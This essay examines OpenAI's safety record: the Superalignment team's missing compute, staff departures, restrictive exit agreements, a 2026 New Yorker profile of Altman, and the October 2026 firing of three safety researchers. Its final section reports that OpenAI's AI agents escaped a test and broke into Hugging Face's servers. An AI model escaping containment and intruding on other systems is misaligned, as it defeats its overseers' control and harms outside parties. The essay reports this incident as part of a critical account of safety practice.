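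The board never said what Altman had supposedly lied about, so people could treat any later incident as the missing example. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Do Not Mess With Scarlett Johansson* quotes a commentator who found it "increasingly clear" that the board had fired Altman for the reasons it gave. The voice dispute could make the accusation of lying more believable, but it became public six months after the firing, so it can't have been what the board was complaining about.

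### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Developers usually correct a model by judging its answers, which stops working once nobody can tell whether the answers are good. The team had no AI that smart to experiment on, so as a substitute it had a weaker AI model supervise a stronger one. It published the results that December.

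OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where "compute" means computing power. On 21 May 2024, the day after Johansson's statement, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that. About six anonymous sources told him that executives also routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

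The promise could be read in several ways. One source said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year. If most of it was due in the fourth year, OpenAI could have given the team very little by May 2024 and still have kept its word. But OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, so it could no longer defend itself that way.

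Kahn's sources also disagreed about when the shortage started. Five said it grew worse after the fight over Altman, which he won, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the team had faced the shortage from the beginning, which would mean OpenAI was already falling short while Sutskever sat on its board.

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024 without criticising anyone. Leike left the same week and explained why on X on 17 May, writing that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes another post, in which he listed security, monitoring and several other problems and doubted that the company was "on a trajectory to get there". OpenAI told the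 roughly 25 people still on the team it was moving them to other groups. It had already fired one former member, Leopold Aschenbrenner, that spring. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* names the other fired researcher as Pavel Izmailov.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They wanted to put more effort into testing the models OpenAI was building and less into theories about how to control future ones. That is reasonable, because nobody can check a theory about a system that doesn't exist yet. But they didn't answer Leike's complaint about computing power, and if OpenAI had changed its mind about the research, it could have said so before the head of the team resigned.

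Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, reported another departure, announced on 22 May by Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher. Krueger warned that technology companies can weaken their critics by dividing them, and stressed that many colleagues were still working on policy and ethics. Goldman counted "many dozens" of people still working on safety.

On 28 May, four days after the Vergecast episode, Fortune (2024) covered OpenAI's new safety committee. Altman was a member, so the committee offered little reassurance to anyone whose main worry was him. Fortune (2024) also reported that by that August, OpenAI had lost nearly half of its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a person.

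### The exit agreements

Leike's posts surprised people partly because former OpenAI employees so rarely criticised the company. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), published in Vox on the day of his posts, gave one reason. OpenAI had departing employees sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it.

The pressure to sign came from equity. Like many startups, OpenAI paid its staff partly in shares of its future value, which vested, or became theirs, in stages. Employees generally think of vested equity as pay they have already earned. At OpenAI, anyone who refused to sign the exit agreement, or signed and then broke it, could lose all of it. For many people that would have meant losing millions of dollars, so the threat could work even if the company never carried it out.

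Altman apologised on Saturday 18 May in a post that *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes at length. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

A second Vox report, published within days, made this harder to believe. Piper had obtained company documents that confirmed the threat, and Altman had signed some that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them, but he still approved this power over his employees' pay without learning how the company used it.

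OpenAI then promised never to cancel vested equity. It also emailed former employees to release them from agreements that bound them but not the company. It was hard to know how many people this freed, and the post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that few had publicly confirmed their release. The post borrowed an idea from internet companies that state on their websites that they have never received a secret government demand for customers' data. If a company's statement disappears, readers can guess that it has received one. Similarly, former employees who were free to criticise OpenAI could say so, and the silence of the others would be a clue that they were still bound.

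The agreements added a lot to people's suspicion because they made polite farewells hard to interpret. When Sutskever said he was leaving for a project that was "very personally meaningful", nobody outside the company could tell whether he had no complaints or wasn't allowed to make them. OpenAI couldn't easily cite former employees' silence as evidence that all was well, because it had paid for silence.

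### Newton and Warzel

Newton linked these stories on the day of Johansson's statement. He argued that OpenAI hadn't been the same company since Altman's return. It had begun as a nonprofit laboratory for developing AI safely, but he thought it now cared about "winning at all costs". He said Altman's treatment of Johansson made the board's charge about candour worth revisiting. Newton and Daniel Newman, an analyst whom Goldman interviewed, both acknowledged that fast-growing startups often go through some turmoil. Newman saw "stress fractures" at OpenAI but still thought Altman was "probably the steadiest hand to run the ship".

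In *OpenAI Just Gave Away the Entire Game*, The Atlantic's Charlie Warzel (2024) focused more on consent. He called the dispute a "microcosm" of generative AI, which companies build from other people's work, generally without permission. In his view, these companies think their goal is too important to wait for anyone's agreement. He quoted Jeff Wu, an OpenAI engineer, who had said in a video that it was "kind of deeply unfair" for a small group to build AI and take everyone's jobs. Warzel told NPR that Johansson's case was a wake-up call because she was powerful and had said no. If a company would ignore her, other people had reason to wonder how it would treat them.

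Both men wrote before The Washington Post's report on the casting. Newton called Sky "a Johansson voice clone", which the later evidence contradicts, but his argument about safety depends on the departures, the lost computing power and the exit agreements, not on the voice.

Warzel was more careful, saying that Johansson's accusations would validate people's suspicions "if true". His larger complaint about training data may well be right, but Sky is an odd example because the actress who recorded the voice had agreed to it.

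Other commentators took the copying for granted. Molla, who kept a running list of OpenAI's gaffes for Sherwood News, stated as fact that the company had tried to make its chatbot sound like Samantha. *What Scarlett Johansson vs. ChatGPT says about AI*, an opinion piece in The Washington Post, accepted that another actress had recorded Sky but still found a coincidence "more fantastical than the robot apocalypse". By then the suspicion had become hard to disprove, because evidence that OpenAI hadn't cloned Johansson's voice only changed the accusation to hiring someone who sounded like her.

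### From the voice to safety

To link the Sky dispute to the danger of advanced AI, a critic has to argue that the dispute showed OpenAI to be dishonest, and then that a dishonest company is probably careless about safety.

The dispute somewhat supports the first step, because a company that left Altman's first approach out of its chronology may leave out other embarrassing facts. But the Post's reporting largely supported OpenAI's central claim that a different actress voiced Sky. Anyone who had taken the voice as proof of lying should have become less sure after 22 May. The exit agreements are much better evidence about Altman's candour, because he made a specific claim about what he knew and reporters could check it against his own signature.

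The second step is weaker, because a company could treat an actress badly and still run excellent tests. Whether OpenAI tests its models properly depends on its staff, its budgets and what it does with bad results, and a casting file contains no evidence about any of these.

Honesty does matter to safety, because outsiders can't see most of the work inside an AI company and have to rely on what it tells them. Doubts about its candour are a good reason to want independent inspectors, though they don't show what the inspectors would find. Some of the same people were also in charge of both the voices and safety. The Post reported that Murati had the final say on the voices, and Kahn's sources said she was one of the executives who turned down the safety team's requests. People had some reason to connect the stories, but Sky added almost nothing to the evidence about safety that the refused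 requests already provided.

### The New Yorker profile and the later Vergecast episode

In April 2026, The New Yorker published a profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that finally gave examples to support the board's charge. According to Tech Brew's summary, it drew on memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who had led safety work at OpenAI and now runs its rival Anthropic. One of Sutskever's memos lists Altman's habits, beginning with "Lying". Neither man is a neutral witness, since Sutskever voted to remove Altman and Amodei competes with him. But Farrow said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that he and Marantz had spoken to well over a hundred people, and that a significant majority were concerned.

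The profile also put the Superalignment team's share of computing power at about 1% or 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. That agrees with Kahn's report from two years earlier. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Those remarks are far more useful for judging the company's priorities than anything he posted about *Her*.

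According to Farrow, Altman didn't deny that he had a problem. He attributed it to wanting to please people and avoid conflict, and said he had at least partly moved past it, but Farrow gave a recent counterexample. After Altman returned in 2023, the law firm WilmerHale investigated the events behind his dismissal. It delivered its findings only orally, and the public got a press release of about 800 words. Altman told Farrow he believed everyone who later joined the board had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that a lie, although Farrow allowed that Altman might have been misinformed.

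The Vergecast discussed the profile on 10 April, in The Verge's *Fear and loathing at OpenAI* (2026). In their notes, Pierce and Patel describe a conversation about the ways in which Altman is "just an exceedingly normal businessman" and whether AI needs a different kind of leader. They suggest the answer depends on how important you think AI will be. This gets closer to the real disagreement than the 2024 episode's question about why people assumed the worst. If AI is ordinary software, a chief executive who tells everyone what they want to hear is mainly a problem for investors and business partners. It is much more serious if his company may build something that people can't control.

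Patel interviewed Farrow the following week on Decoder, another Verge podcast. Patel said the profile "validates a lot of feelings people have had" about Altman, but he also complained that people discussing AI's promise and danger tend to skip over whether the products work.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The argument about OpenAI's safety work has involved a concrete incident since July 2026, when the company disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August, Calcalist reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of its models. As in 2024, the company gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), so disbanding the team doesn't by itself prove that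 the work stopped.

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct but wouldn't disclose the specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

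Each of the three gives a different account. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says the company told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he wrote that talking to METR was his job.

Wang says OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

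Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow their reasoning well enough to catch dangerous behaviour. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

These accounts are partly compatible, since someone can break a rule about confidential information while doing useful safety work. They conflict most sharply over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, but *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety oversight bodies, says that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". Dated copies of the policies would do much to settle this, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

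The letter is also less critical of OpenAI's past than the company's critics might expect. The three write that they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the week of their dismissal, which doesn't fit the view that OpenAI has silenced its researchers ever since Altman's return. They also published their criticism about a week after losing their jobs. Under the exit agreements that Vox exposed in May 2024, a former employee could have lost millions of dollars for doing the same.
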